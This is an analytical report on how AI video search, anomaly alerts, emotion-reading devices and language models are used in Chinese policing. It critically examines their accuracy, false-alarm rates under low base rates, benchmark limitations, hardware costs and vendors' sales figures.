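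These figures help explain why small objects are hard to match to a description. A head is roughly an eighth of an adult's height, so it occupies about four rows of pixels in a picture 32 pixels high. A red hat may still be visible as a red smudge, but glasses or the logo on a cap will have disappeared, leaving nothing in the picture to match those parts of the officer's description.

Searching for behaviour can work well too, at least under test conditions. Vu and colleagues searched a collection of 36,773 images using 1,978 descriptions of people, many of them doing something unusual. The right image ranked first for 85.1 percent of the descriptions and in the top five for 97.7 percent. However, the method used several large models, some of them commercial cloud services, and the collection consists of still images. The task includes distinguishing walking down stairs from falling down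 them, which can look much the same in a single frame.

Results on actual surveillance video are weaker. Park and colleagues wrote 1,041 multiple-choice questions about recordings from UCF-Crime, a collection of real surveillance footage that includes crimes. Some questions came with a photograph of the person concerned. Their system chose the right answer 66.0 percent of the time, but it was poor at finding the moment that proved the answer. They scored this by dividing the overlap between the system's interval and the correct one by the total time the two covered. If a fight lasts from 2:00 to 3:00 and the system points to 2:30 to 3:30, the score is 30 seconds out of 90, or 33 percent. The system averaged 13.6 percent, about ten points better than earlier systems of the same type. An officer would often have to watch the surrounding footage too.

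How well a search works also depends on the query. *Understanding the Performance Plateau in Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2026) compares 14 methods on three collections of general video and finds that they do best with short, simple descriptions, such as a single action or a colour. All of them do worse with complicated events and activities that have several steps. "A woman wearing a red hat" is therefore a much easier query than "a man who puts down a bag, talks to someone and leaves without it", though the second may be closer to what an investigator wants to find.

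### The trouble with "without"

Searches do worse when the description says that something is absent. Kim and colleagues cite a test in which CLIP scored 82 percent on ordinary queries and 3 percent on the negated versions. When they used SigLIP 2 to search for a car with no traffic light, the top five results all showed traffic lights.

They explain the failure with a simplified model in which each concept adds its own amount to the score. For "dog", the amount is α × β, where α is how strongly the picture shows a dog and β is the weight that the query gives to dogs. For the query "a cat without a dog", a picture without a dog can score higher than an otherwise identical picture with one only if β is negative. But the training pictures that match this description contain no dogs, so α is zero in all of them and changing β doesn't affect their scores. Rewarding correct pairs therefore doesn't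 push β below zero. At best, β is zero and the search ignores dogs instead of rejecting them. Kim and colleagues argue that training on incorrect pairs doesn't reliably solve the problem either.

Their remedy is to look for the unwanted object separately and subtract a penalty when it appears. They tested this on pictures that often contained the unwanted object. On a scale where 100 means every correct picture ranks above every wrong one, the method raised CLIP's score from 63.2 to 82.8. Another group retrained CLIP on descriptions containing negation, using the approach of *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025). The retrained model scored 68.8 on the same pictures but became worse at ordinary searches.

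This weakness matters because the products' makers advertise such searches. Hikvision's white paper gives the example of a person walking a dog without a lead, and the magazine a&s China tried "riding an electric motorcycle without a helmet". A plain two-encoder search could easily return riders with helmets. Hikvision may have added a separate helmet detector or special training, but the magazine's report that the results were "relevant" doesn't show whether the riders were bareheaded.

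### A match is not an identification

A description can fit many people. Suppose the cameras in a district film 100,000 people in a day, and one in a thousand is a woman in a red hat. Even a search that makes no mistakes will return 100 women, and the officer still won't know which of them to look for.

Researchers run into the same problem with much smaller collections. In one search in *Enhancing Visual Representation for Text-based Person Searching* (2024), two of the first five results showed the wrong person. Both fitted the description but also had a shoulder bag, which the software couldn't use to rule them out because the query hadn't mentioned bags. In *Improving Text-based Person Search via Part-level Cross-modal Correspondence* (2025), typical wrong matches also differ from the right person by a bag or the colour of their clothes. Witnesses often get such details wrong, and people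 can change them, for example by taking off a coat.

The person may also not be in the footage. A ranking puts someone first even when the right person isn't among the candidates. The tests on pedestrian pictures always include the right person, which makes them easier than a real investigation. A score threshold can produce an empty list, but it won't remove a stranger who scores highly. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes a check for the equivalent problem in face recognition. If the person is in the database, other photographs of the same person should also rank highly. The check needs several photographs already known to show one person, which a search for an unknown woman in street video doesn't have.

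Once the officer selects one of the results, AcuSeek's companion tool, AcuSearch, can look for the same person or vehicle on other cameras and arrange the sightings in a timeline. One of those cameras may have a clear view of the woman's face, which face recognition can compare with identity records. But if the officer selected the wrong woman, the timeline will show her movements instead, and even a correct face match will give police the name of someone who has nothing to do with the case.

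## How does software decide that behaviour is abnormal?

An officer starts a text search knowing what to look for, but software sends alerts without being asked, so somebody has to decide in advance what it should react to. There are three common methods. An engineer can write a rule, a model can learn what a scene normally looks like and react to anything different, or a multimodal model can compare the video with a description or instruction in words. A single product can combine these methods, and Olcott doesn't specify which of them Chinese police use.

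### Rules written in advance

A rule needs a detection program that finds each person and vehicle in the picture and follows them from frame to frame. An engineer draws a line or zone on the picture and sets a limit. The software then raises an alert when, for example, someone crosses the line, someone stays in the zone for more than three minutes, or it counts more than 50 people there.

Manufacturers have written rules for political behaviour too. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* quotes a 2020 demonstration in which Dahua said its software alerts the police if a person holds a banner in view of the camera for "a certain period of time".

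Anyone can understand such a rule and check whether the software applied it correctly, but it measures only a rough substitute for what the police want to know. A three-minute limit on a bridge flags anglers and people waiting for friends, and misses someone who climbs the railing after one minute. A shorter limit would catch that person, but also many more anglers.

Somebody also has to choose the limit, and the purchase documents may not state it. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a 2023 tender for an AI platform in Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district. The town's database drew on 2,300 video sources, and the technology company Baidu was chosen to build the platform. The platform had to "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms", which it could pass to the "City Brain", a system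 that combines data from across the district. The tender did not specify what kind of gathering should trigger an alarm. A dance class in a square, a queue outside a shop and a protest can all exceed the same head count, so whoever set the limit also decided how many harmless gatherings would be reported to the authorities.

Crowd monitoring can have a simple safety purpose. *Smart tech providing safer streets in Shanghai*, a China Daily article (Zhou, 2021), describes how police watched crowds in Huangpu, the district that includes the riverside Bund, over a May Day holiday when nearly 17 million tourists came to the city. Officers could disperse people or send them round a one-way route before the crowding became dangerous. A rule suits this task because the danger comes directly from the number of people in a space.

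### Models that learn what is normal

Nobody can write a rule for everything that might go wrong. The alternative is to give a model ordinary footage and have it score how far new footage departs from it. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested a simple version. The program turns every normal frame into an embedding and stores it. It then compares each new frame with the five most similar ones in the store:

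anomaly score = 1 − average cosine similarity to the five nearest normal frames

If the five similarities average 0.95, the score is 0.05, and if they average 0.70, it is 0.30. The software raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

This method can flag events that no engineer thought of. It also flags harmless events, because it measures rarity rather than danger. The anomalies in Rashidi's test footage include a bicycle on a footpath and a person running.

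Researchers usually rate such detectors by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector gets 100 percent, and random guessing gets 50. Rashidi's detectors averaged 70.4 percent when the normal footage and the test footage came from the same collection, and 49.9 percent when they came from different ones. The strongest of the four image models scored 90.1 percent when both came from the same footpath. With the same normal footage, it scored 35.0 percent on ShanghaiTech, a collection filmed around a university campus, because the new background made ordinary frames seem abnormal.

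At a threshold that caught 90 percent of the abnormal frames, the median detector raised about 31,931 false alarms an hour. Rashidi counted each wrongly flagged frame as a separate alarm, at ten frames a second, while a real product would merge neighbouring frames into one alert. But at that rate the detector flagged roughly 89 percent of ordinary frames, so the merged alerts would still be almost continuous.

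A fixed camera can record its own normal footage for weeks before anyone switches on the alerts, so Rashidi's claim that surveillance always involves unfamiliar scenes seems too strong. For such a camera, the 70.4 percent is the more relevant figure, at least until snow, roadworks or a festival changes what is normal. Rashidi deliberately chose a simple detector, but more elaborate models, which learn from examples of crimes as well as ordinary footage, also have trouble in new places. *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 56.1 percent for a model trained on ShanghaiTech and tested on UCF-Crime, the collection of real surveillance footage, and 55.9 percent when the two datasets were swapped. Both results beat the older methods in the comparison.

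### Multimodal models that work from words

A multimodal model needs no prior footage of the place it will monitor. In one method, the program stores descriptions of normal activity and of incidents such as fights and robberies, then measures how closely each short clip matches each description. But ordinary clips also get high similarity scores for descriptions of violence, partly because the embeddings of pictures and texts have a large component in common.

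*VIDE* (Nguetche, Belal and colleagues, 2026) reduces this error by combining descriptions with learned normality. Its program estimates what is normal in a video from the least suspicious clips, then scores the other clips by how far they depart from that in the direction of each type of incident. It reached an AUC of 90.3 percent on UCF-Crime, 95.9 on XD-Violence, which consists of film scenes and YouTube videos, and 95.3 on a third collection, MSAD. It did so without training on any of the three, which shows that multimodal models have made progress on unfamiliar scenes. However, the program uses the whole recording, including what happens after the incident, while a live alert would have to rely on earlier footage.

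The other way is to have the model answer in words. *CoReVAD* (2026) describes a system that cuts video into 30-frame segments and gives eight frames from each to a multimodal model, which writes a description and an anomaly score. *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a related method that turns the activities and interactions of people and objects into text before looking for anything unusual. An officer who receives such an alert can read why the system raised it, which a score or head count alone would not explain.

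The accuracy of these systems depends heavily on how someone words the instruction. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) gave clips of one to three seconds to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025, and asked it to reply with 1 for abnormal behaviour or 0 for normal. On three-second clips from the ShanghaiTech collection, one general instruction produced no false alarms but caught only 4.5 percent of the abnormal clips. When the researchers added a list of behaviours to look for, such as fighting and theft, it caught 53.3 percent, and 81.2 percent of its alerts were correct. But the list also removed much of the advantage over rules, since somebody again had to think of the behaviours beforehand. On CHAD, a collection with sharper pictures, the best combination caught 33.6 percent. Longer and more detailed instructions often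 did worse than medium ones.

Some newer and larger models err in the opposite direction, warning of danger when there is none. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) tests whether models can warn of danger while a video is playing, and includes videos in which nothing dangerous happens. On 105 harmless driving clips, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised at least one warning in 97.1 percent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 81.9 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 51.4 percent. On harmless videos from homes, Gemini's share fell to 57.9 percent and GPT-5.4's to 15.8 percent. All three companies have since released stronger models, but the results indicate that more capable models don't necessarily raise alarms at the right level of risk.

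### The behaviours on Olcott's list

Each method would treat the Financial Times' examples differently. The limits and instructions in this table are invented.

| Behaviour | Rule | Departure from normal | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd build-up | More than 50 people in the zone | Far more people than this square usually has | "Is a crowd forming?" |
| Erratic driving | A car crosses the lane marking three times in ten seconds | A path unlike those of other cars here | "Is anyone driving dangerously?" |
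| Unauthorised entry | Someone crosses the fence line after 8 pm | A person where nobody usually walks | "Is someone climbing the fence?" |
| Lingering by a bridge | Someone stays by the railing for three minutes | A person standing where others keep moving | "Does this person seem about to jump?" |

Unauthorised entry is the easiest to detect, because a line drawn on the camera image can match the legal boundary almost exactly. The software only has to tell a person from an animal such as a cat, although it may not be able to tell an intruder from a guard. A trained model is well suited to detecting erratic driving because most cars follow similar paths, but it would also flag a driver who swerves round a pothole. Crowds are easy to count, but it is hard to decide which ones matter.

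Lingering is the hardest behaviour to judge because the alert depends on a forecast of what the person will do. A multimodal model could base that forecast on whether someone by a railing has put down a bag or climbed onto the ledge, as well as on how long they have been there. It could also avoid raising an alert for someone holding a fishing rod.

### What the benchmark scores measure

*Look Inside Each Video* (Song and Lee, 2026) shows that much of an AUC above 90 percent can come from the easier task of comparing frames from different videos, so such a score does not establish that a system is ready for street use. The usual test pools the frames from hundreds of videos, then compares abnormal frames with normal ones. Only 0.388 percent of these pairs come from the same video in the UCF-Crime dataset, and only 0.071 percent in XD-Violence.

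A program can therefore do well by recognising which videos contain an incident, without identifying when it occurs. Song and Lee built programs that give a whole video a single score. Such a program can't distinguish the start of a fight from the quiet footage before it, yet the best ones reached 81.4 percent on UCF-Crime and 97.2 percent on ShanghaiTech. The researchers also replaced every frame's score with the average for its video in 120 trained detectors. The detectors kept a median of 98.8 percent of their margin above chance.

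Some detectors can tell when in a video the abnormal behaviour occurs. One that scored 97.7 percent overall on ShanghaiTech still scored 82.6 percent when Song and Lee compared frames only within the same video. Nguetche and colleagues found a similar gap in the method they set out to improve, which scored 83 to 92 percent at telling videos apart but only 58 to 72 percent at finding the right moment within them.

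A street camera produces one continuous recording, nearly all of it ordinary, so the software's main task is to find the abnormal moments within it. If a control room applies one threshold to all its cameras, scores also need to be comparable between cameras. Nguetche and colleagues report that the average score of ordinary clips varied from video to video by as much as, or more than, the typical difference between ordinary and abnormal clips. With a single threshold, some cameras would send alerts constantly while others missed real incidents. Police would have to adjust each camera separately or buy software that does so.

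AUC also doesn't show what share of alerts are correct, which is called precision. Average precision measures this by averaging the precision at each threshold as the detector catches more of the abnormal frames. VIDE's average precision was 86.8 percent on XD-Violence but only 43.3 percent on UCF-Crime.

### Hikvision's 90 percent

Hikvision (2025) advertised "90% fewer false alarms compared to traditional AI cameras" when it launched its DeepinViewX cameras on 1 July 2025. The cameras are for perimeter protection, which means detecting people or vehicles that enter a protected area. The company says its large AI models can tell real threats from moving tree shadows, small animals and bright lights.

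In its launch statement, the company doesn't identify the traditional cameras, describe the test or give the number of false alarms before and after. A 90 percent reduction from 100 false alarms a day would still leave the operator with ten to check, while the same reduction from ten would leave only one. The company also doesn't report how many real intruders the new cameras miss. This matters because a higher alarm threshold alone could explain the reduction, but could also make the cameras miss more intruders.

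The claim is plausible for its purpose, since older motion detectors react to shadows and animals, and a model that recognises a cat can discard the alarm. It doesn't apply to crowds or people on bridges, where the false alarms come from people behaving innocently. The improvement Hikvision advertises also varies by task across its own products. For traffic cameras announced four weeks later, Hikvision (2025) claimed 60 percent fewer false alarms about stopped vehicles, fallen objects and pedestrians, and 75 percent fewer about seat belts and drivers' phones.

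### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Even a 90 percent reduction may leave far more false alerts than true ones because of the base rate, which is how common an event is among all the cases a system examines. In an invented example, a town has 175 cameras, the number in the Yaodu tender, and the software assesses 1,000 events per camera each day, such as a person stopping or a car changing lane. One event in 100,000 is a real emergency. The software catches 90 percent of the emergencies and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of ordinary events.

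The cameras judge 175,000 events a day, of which 1.75 on average are real. The software catches 90 percent of those, or about 1.6. It also flags 0.1 percent of the roughly 175,000 ordinary events, which makes 175 false alerts. In general,

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate, r is the share of real events that the software catches and f is the share of ordinary events that it flags. Here the precision is 0.9 percent, even though the software judges 99.9 percent of ordinary events correctly.

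| | Flags 0.1% of ordinary events | Flags 0.01% of ordinary events |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| False alerts a day | 175 | 17.5 |
| Precision | 0.9% | about 8% |
| Alerts to check for each real emergency found | 112 | 12 |

The second column shows the results with Hikvision's 90 percent reduction, if the software still catches as many emergencies. More than nine in ten alerts are still false. For half of the alerts to be correct, the software could flag only about one in 111,000 ordinary events.

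A model can do well in a test and poorly on the street because abnormal behaviour is much rarer there. In the four collections Rashidi used, between 5.9 and 82 percent of the frames were abnormal. In the test by Yao and colleagues, abnormal clips were also common enough for a model to achieve a precision above 80 percent. The same model would have a far lower precision on a street where something abnormal happens once a week.

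Whether 8 percent is good enough depends on how much harm false alerts and missed events do. If an operator needs ten seconds to check the screen for a possible suicide, even the 177 alerts a day in the first column take only about half an hour. With the improved software, an officer who goes to the bridge after every alert makes about 12 visits for every person in danger. Most of the other people visited lose a minute answering a polite question. Many people would accept that for the chance of saving a life.

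The police can also improve precision without better software by putting cameras where the danger is greatest. If real emergencies are ten times as common among the events judged at one bridge, precision there rises to about 8 percent, even with the original false alarm rate. A system that watches the whole town for the same behaviour loses this advantage.

False alerts are harder to justify when an alert leads to a search, an interrogation or an entry in a police file, because 11 of the 12 people are then harmed for something they didn't do. Staff may also get so used to false alerts that they stop taking alerts seriously and miss emergencies the software detected.

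The base rate also depends on what an alert is supposed to detect. Crowds are common in a city, so most alerts about a crowd of more than 50 people may well be correct. But if the police treat the same alerts as warnings of a protest, nearly all of them will be false.

### Emotion and intent

Some companies offer to measure what is happening inside a person's body. At a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026, the camera maker Tiandy showed a device that estimates heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and blood flow for up to six people at once. Zhang (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post article *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* that people had to stand in front of the camera for about ten seconds. Tiandy recommended the device for the waiting area of an interrogation suite, where conditions are very different from those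 on a busy street. It could also warn of a medical crisis there.

The company said the results were more than 90 percent accurate, which means little without a definition of accuracy. If it means that a reading lies within 10 percent of the true value, a systolic blood pressure of 130 could appear as anything from 117, which is normal, to 143, which is high. Even a correct reading has many possible explanations. A detainee's heart may race because of guilt, fear of the police, illness or climbing stairs.

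According to the article's subheading, equipment firms claim that cameras can measure suspects' "core motivation". Vital signs may show that someone is agitated, but they cannot show motivation, because two people with the same pulse can want different things.

Chinese institutions already use software intended to read emotions. Ryan and colleagues report that Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a face recognition roll call that flagged prisoners who supposedly showed signs of anger. A prison psychologist would then intervene. Prisoners who know about such a system have a reason to control their faces, so a calm expression at roll call is weak evidence that they are calm.

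The scientific evidence is unfavourable to these products. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists, reviewed the research on faces and found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but often express anger in other ways and also scowl when they aren't angry, for example when concentrating. Expressions also vary between cultures, situations and individuals. A camera that detects scowls very accurately may therefore still be poor at detecting anger.

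Inferring intentions is even harder. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a scheme in which airport officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception. It cited reviews of more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception from behaviour no better, or only slightly better, than chance, and it recommended limiting the scheme's funding. Software might find cues that people overlook, but to train and test it a manufacturer would need many recordings of people whose intentions were independently known. Such recordings are hard to obtain for rare acts of violence.

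Products that react to hostile acts have an easier task. At another police fair, in Lianyungang in September 2026, the Chinese company Nexwise showed a robot dog that fires a net at a person who raises a knife. Tay (2026) reports in the Straits Times article *How to catch a baddie* that the robot can respond on its own to more than 200 scenarios and that Nexwise has sold such devices to 30 Chinese cities. A raised knife is visible, so the robot doesn't need to infer what the person is thinking. But a false alarm does more harm here than on a bridge, because the robot may have fired its net at a street cook before an officer has looked at the screen.

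## Where does the processing happen, and what does the upgrade cost?

The programs that search video and raise alerts can run in a distant data centre, on a server near the cameras or in the cameras themselves. The last two options are called edge processing. Where the programs run affects how much video crosses the network, how large a model the police can use and what equipment a town has to buy.

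### Three routes for the same video

In the older arrangement, all the video passes through a local server to a data centre for analysis. A camera that sends 4 megabits a second produces about 43 gigabytes a day. A town with 175 such cameras sends about 7.6 terabytes a day, nearly all of it showing nothing of interest. The data centre can run the largest models, but somebody has to pay for enough computing power to analyse every camera's video. The system also can't issue an alert until the video has arrived and a processor is free.

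Some authorities keep their old cameras and replace only the local servers, Olcott reports. The new machines, which she calls "AI PCs", analyse the video and need to send on only the results. Suppose each camera records 1,000 events a day, and the AI PC forwards a 200-kilobyte picture and a 2-kilobyte embedding for each. It would then send about 0.2 gigabytes a day per camera, roughly a two-hundredth of the full video. But the old camera still limits what the software can recognise. A hat that the camera records as a red smudge will still be a smudge after the upgrade. Because the cameras stay the same, people in the street cannot see the upgrade, and a count of new cameras would miss it.

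A new camera with its own AI chip can analyse images itself. The chip turns the raw signal from the image sensor into a digital picture, and a model in the camera processes it immediately.

| | Old camera and data centre | Old camera and AI PC | New camera with AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of analysis | Data centre | Server near the cameras | Camera |
| What must reach the data centre | All the video | Alerts, pictures and embeddings | Alerts, pictures and embeddings |
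| Delay before an alert | Longest | Shorter | Shortest |
| Cloud computing bill | Highest | Lower | Lowest |
| Largest practical model | Very large | Medium | Small |

Network traffic falls this much only if the recordings stay on local storage until someone requests them. If the police want weeks of footage in a central archive, all the video still has to cross the network, so edge processing saves only computing.

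Experts told Olcott that local analysis alerts the authorities to suspicious activity sooner, but she gives no figures. A good network carries video across a city in a fraction of a second, so most of the gain probably comes from not waiting for a busy data centre. Saving a few seconds could matter when a car swerves into oncoming traffic, but it matters much less for someone lingering on a bridge if the software waits three minutes before raising an alert.

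The cost of buying AI PCs, and of powering and repairing them at many sites, also offsets some of a town's saving on cloud computing. Processors in a data centre can switch to whichever cameras are busy, while a chip inside a camera usually serves only that camera.

### Fitting a large model into a small device

Manufacturers state a chip's speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. Dahua's *2025 年年度报告摘要* (2026), the summary of its annual report, describes how the company shrinks its models to run on cameras with as little as 2 TOPS. Like Hikvision, it uses distillation. It also stores the models' parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, less precisely and removes parts that contribute little. Dahua's edge servers have tens to hundreds of TOPS and, according to the company, can run multimodal models with around ten billion parameters.

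A model of this kind needs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. If a picture and a short instruction take up 500 tokens, a model with ten billion parameters needs about ten trillion operations to assess them. That would take a 2-TOPS camera at least five seconds. A 200-TOPS server could assess up to 20 pictures a second, or one from each of 175 cameras about every nine seconds. Real chips are slower because they never use their full capacity. The model would also need about 5 gigabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter, far more than a cheap camera is likely to have.

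Hikvision's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) claims a 50 percent cut in the memory its large models need. This makes them cheaper to install, but the figure doesn't show how much accuracy the smaller versions lose.

Hikvision sorts its edge products into four levels. The simplest, L1, detects moving people, vehicles and animals. L2 also identifies their attributes and behaviour, L3 connects pictures with text, and L4 recommends or makes decisions. An "AI camera" in a tender can therefore have very different capabilities. Datong's police asked for cameras that register gender, posture and clothing. These sound like L2, which doesn't require a language model.

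Manufacturers also divide the work between devices. Hikvision describes a camera that finds a target with a wide-angle lens, then zooms in and follows it with a second lens. A larger system elsewhere then checks the pictures and discards false alarms. Hikvision says this raised the accuracy of identifying violations during hazardous work to 95 percent. That figure doesn't apply to a city street, because a worksite has clear safety rules. But the same division would suit police cameras, because a small model can run all the time and the large one needs to run only when the small one detects something.

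### The chip supplier

The chips in these cameras have created a new supply chain. One person "with direct knowledge of the matter" told Olcott that Hikvision's supplier was Shanghai Fullhan Microelectronics. Olcott adds that Fullhan's financial disclosures show rapid growth tied to the upgrade, but doesn't give the figures.

Hikvision's accounts neither confirm nor contradict this, because the annual report doesn't name the company's five largest suppliers. The largest received Rmb2.3bn in 2025, or 4.8 percent of Hikvision's purchases, and the five together received 14.5 percent. Hikvision says it maintains a "diversified supply network" and sells more than 30,000 products, so Fullhan is probably one of several chip suppliers. Fullhan's growth would be weak evidence of police demand in any case, because Hikvision earned 37 percent of its revenue outside China in 2025 and many of its Chinese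 customers are businesses.

### What the tenders add up to

Yaodu budgeted Rmb900,000 ($132,455) for 175 high-definition cameras with video analysis, or about Rmb5,100 per camera. Olcott doesn't say whether this includes poles, cables and servers. She gives no budget for Datong's long list of Hikvision equipment, but reports that Hikvision's distributors, rather than the company, bid for such contracts.

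Yaodu's budget was among the smallest of the 12. The largest, about Rmb10mn, would buy about 1,900 cameras at the same price, fewer than the 2,300 video sources connected to the AI platform in the Shanghai town of Zhangjiang. Replacing the roughly 200,000 cameras in Beijing's Sharp Eyes plan would cost about Rmb1bn. Olcott concludes that authorities are adding AI to existing networks instead of rebuilding them. Dahua likewise promises its city customers that they can reuse old equipment. Olcott's explanation is the most likely one, although the small budgets could also be for a trial or the first stage of a larger project.

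Analysts estimated that the authorities spent Rmb300bn on hardware and installation for the first generation in the mid-2010s. The 12 tenders total between Rmb20mn and Rmb111mn, depending on how many were near the top of the range. That is less than 0.04 percent of the earlier sum, but the comparison is between a handful of purchases and a national programme.

The tenders are not a reliable basis for a national total either. China has about 3,000 counties and urban districts, and if each issued one tender, the total would be between Rmb2.7bn and Rmb30bn. But nobody knows how many will buy, or how often. Yaodu is a town, and a county can contain a dozen or more towns, each with its own budget. A tender's budget may also differ from the final price. Still, the calculation suggests that a single round of purchases on this scale would cost at most about a tenth as much as the original network.

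The upgrade looks modest mainly because each authority is buying so little. It isn't clear that the new equipment is cheaper per camera. Olcott doesn't name the analysts behind the Rmb300bn estimate or explain which cameras they counted. The estimate works out at Rmb15,000 per camera if it covered Skynet's 20 million cameras, or Rmb1,700 if it covered the 176 million, including private ones, that IHS Markit estimated for 2016. Yaodu's Rmb5,100 lies between the two.

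### What holds local governments back

The new cameras that some authorities balk at buying can cost up to three times more than older equipment, according to the Hikvision salesperson who spoke to Olcott. Upgrading adds less to an authority's spending if its existing cameras are old enough to need replacing anyway. In an invented example, an ordinary camera costs Rmb1,500 and an AI camera Rmb4,500. A town replacing a failed camera pays Rmb3,000 extra for the AI version, while a town whose camera still works pays the full Rmb4,500 to upgrade.

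Many cameras from the mid-2010s are wearing out. A person familiar with Hikvision's business said years of weather, particularly hot, humid summers, had damaged them. Towns may therefore buy AI cameras gradually as old ones fail, and use AI PCs where the cameras still work. Renting, as in the Jiading tender, is another way to avoid a large bill.

Some local governments are struggling to pay for what they have already ordered. Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) warns of this in general terms, listing "adjustments in fiscal spending" and customers' reduced ability to pay among the company's main risks. The 2025 report repeats the warning about payment.

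The clearest case is Xinjiang, where Hikvision announced in 2024 that it was pulling out of five contracts. One person with direct knowledge told Olcott that payment problems triggered the decision. The United States had also put Hikvision on a trade blacklist in 2019 over its role in the repression of Uyghurs, which may also have contributed. The withdrawal doesn't show that anyone switched off the cameras. Hikvision is ultimately controlled by CETC, the military contractor whose subsidiary supplied Xinjiang's predictive platform. If the unnamed source is right, even a company under state control would not tolerate unpaid bills indefinitely, in the region where the authorities had invested most heavily in surveillance.

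Hikvision's customers paid more promptly in 2025. The money they owed fell from Rmb37.9bn to Rmb29.8bn over the year, and the cash Hikvision's operations generated nearly doubled, which the company attributes to better collection. These figures cover all its customers, so they don't show whether local governments have caught up on their payments. Hikvision says it has tightened its management of unpaid bills. If that means turning down customers who pay late, the poorest counties may find it harder to buy the new equipment.

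### Is police demand growing?

Another person familiar with Hikvision's business expected government investment to increase rapidly. "This is a new trend," the person told Olcott, adding that the government had made it "very clear" to companies that they must put more AI into cameras. But telling manufacturers to do this doesn't give towns the money to buy the cameras.

Hikvision's sales show no such increase through the end of 2025. The closest available measure is the revenue of its Public Sector Group, which sells to Chinese government bodies. All amounts are in billions of renminbi.

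| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Sector Group | 15.35 | 13.47 | 12.91 |
| Main business abroad | 23.98 | 25.99 | 27.22 |
| Whole company | 89.34 | 92.50 | 92.51 |

Hikvision's public sector revenue fell 12 percent in 2024 and another 4 percent in 2025, even though the company launched hundreds of products with large AI models in 2025. According to a stockbroker's note from August 2025, revenue fell 2.1 percent in the first half of that year, which implies a drop of about 5.6 percent in the second half. The State Council issued its "AI+" plan that August, but the plan brought no immediate recovery in sales.

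The Public Sector Group also sells systems for traffic, flood control, gas leaks, parking and care of the elderly, so police purchases could be growing even as the group's total revenue shrinks. Hikvision doesn't publish the police share, but if it was 30 percent of the group's revenue in 2024 and sales to everyone else fell by 10 percent in 2025, police purchases would have risen by nearly 10 percent. Police purchases are even harder to trace because Hikvision may record equipment sold through distributors under its small and medium business group. But that group's revenue fell by 26 percent in 2025, partly because Hikvision had its dealers reduce their stock.

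Dahua's results don't suggest a boom either. Its revenue rose 1.75 percent to Rmb32.74bn in 2025, though Dahua doesn't separate out government customers. Police may also have bought from Huawei or smaller firms, so two companies' accounts cannot rule out growth across the market. But the accounts make it unlikely that police nationwide had begun ordering on a large scale by the end of 2025.

Hikvision's revenue was growing again in early 2026, before Olcott's article appeared. The company reported first-quarter revenue of Rmb20.72bn, 11.78 percent more than a year earlier (Hikvision, 2026). That total includes overseas sales and sales of robots, car electronics and smart home products, as well as cameras for the Chinese police.

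## What do language models do in police work away from the cameras?

Police forces also handle large amounts of text, including emergency calls, witness statements, incident logs and reports. LLMs are better suited to this work than to video, and Chinese police began announcing in early 2025 that they were using them, usually naming DeepSeek. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released its R1 model in January 2025 and let anyone download it, so a police force can run it on its own computers without sending case files to an outside firm.

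| Task | What goes in | What comes out | The officer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | A call or report | A label or priority | Defines and corrects the labels |
| Answering questions | A question in ordinary words | An answer, figure or chart | Checks it against the records |
| Linking records | Statements, number plates, bank transfers | A list of possible connections | Investigates them |
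| Dispatch | The incident and the officers available | A proposed team and equipment | Approves or changes the proposal |
| Drafting | Notes, records and statistics | A report or form | Edits and signs it |

The last column shows how such systems are supposed to work. Not every design includes that step.

### DeepSeek in the bureaus

Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its City Brain, a data platform like Pudong's, had added DeepSeek-R1 to help process information, as Ryan and colleagues report. Many public security bureaus made similar announcements that year, often mentioning risk prediction, dispatch and data analysis. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu, gave slightly more detail on WeChat, saying that their system combines video, sensor readings and other data, and can "analyse suspect trajectories and vehicle characteristics" to help decide where officers should go.

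These are police announcements, with no test results. China Services Info's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025) describes a virtual police officer in the new City Brain, called Jingxiao'ai, which answers residents' legal questions and guides them through tasks such as household registration. In 2020, before this version, City Brain helped police catch a fugitive within 17 minutes by matching a man on the street to a wanted person.

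The name DeepSeek also covers models of very different sizes. In its plan for the 2026 traffic system upgrade, the Shanghai Public Security Bureau wants to start with a 32-billion-parameter version and distil it into versions with 8 billion or even 1 billion. Even a larger model doesn't need a data centre. *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests on police crash reports from Kentucky. The reports contained names and licence numbers, so the researchers used only models that could run on local hardware. One was a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which takes up 35 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. The graphics card in their workstation had 48 gigabytes of memory. A county police force could afford such a machine, so an announcement that it has "integrated DeepSeek" doesn't show much about what its system can do.

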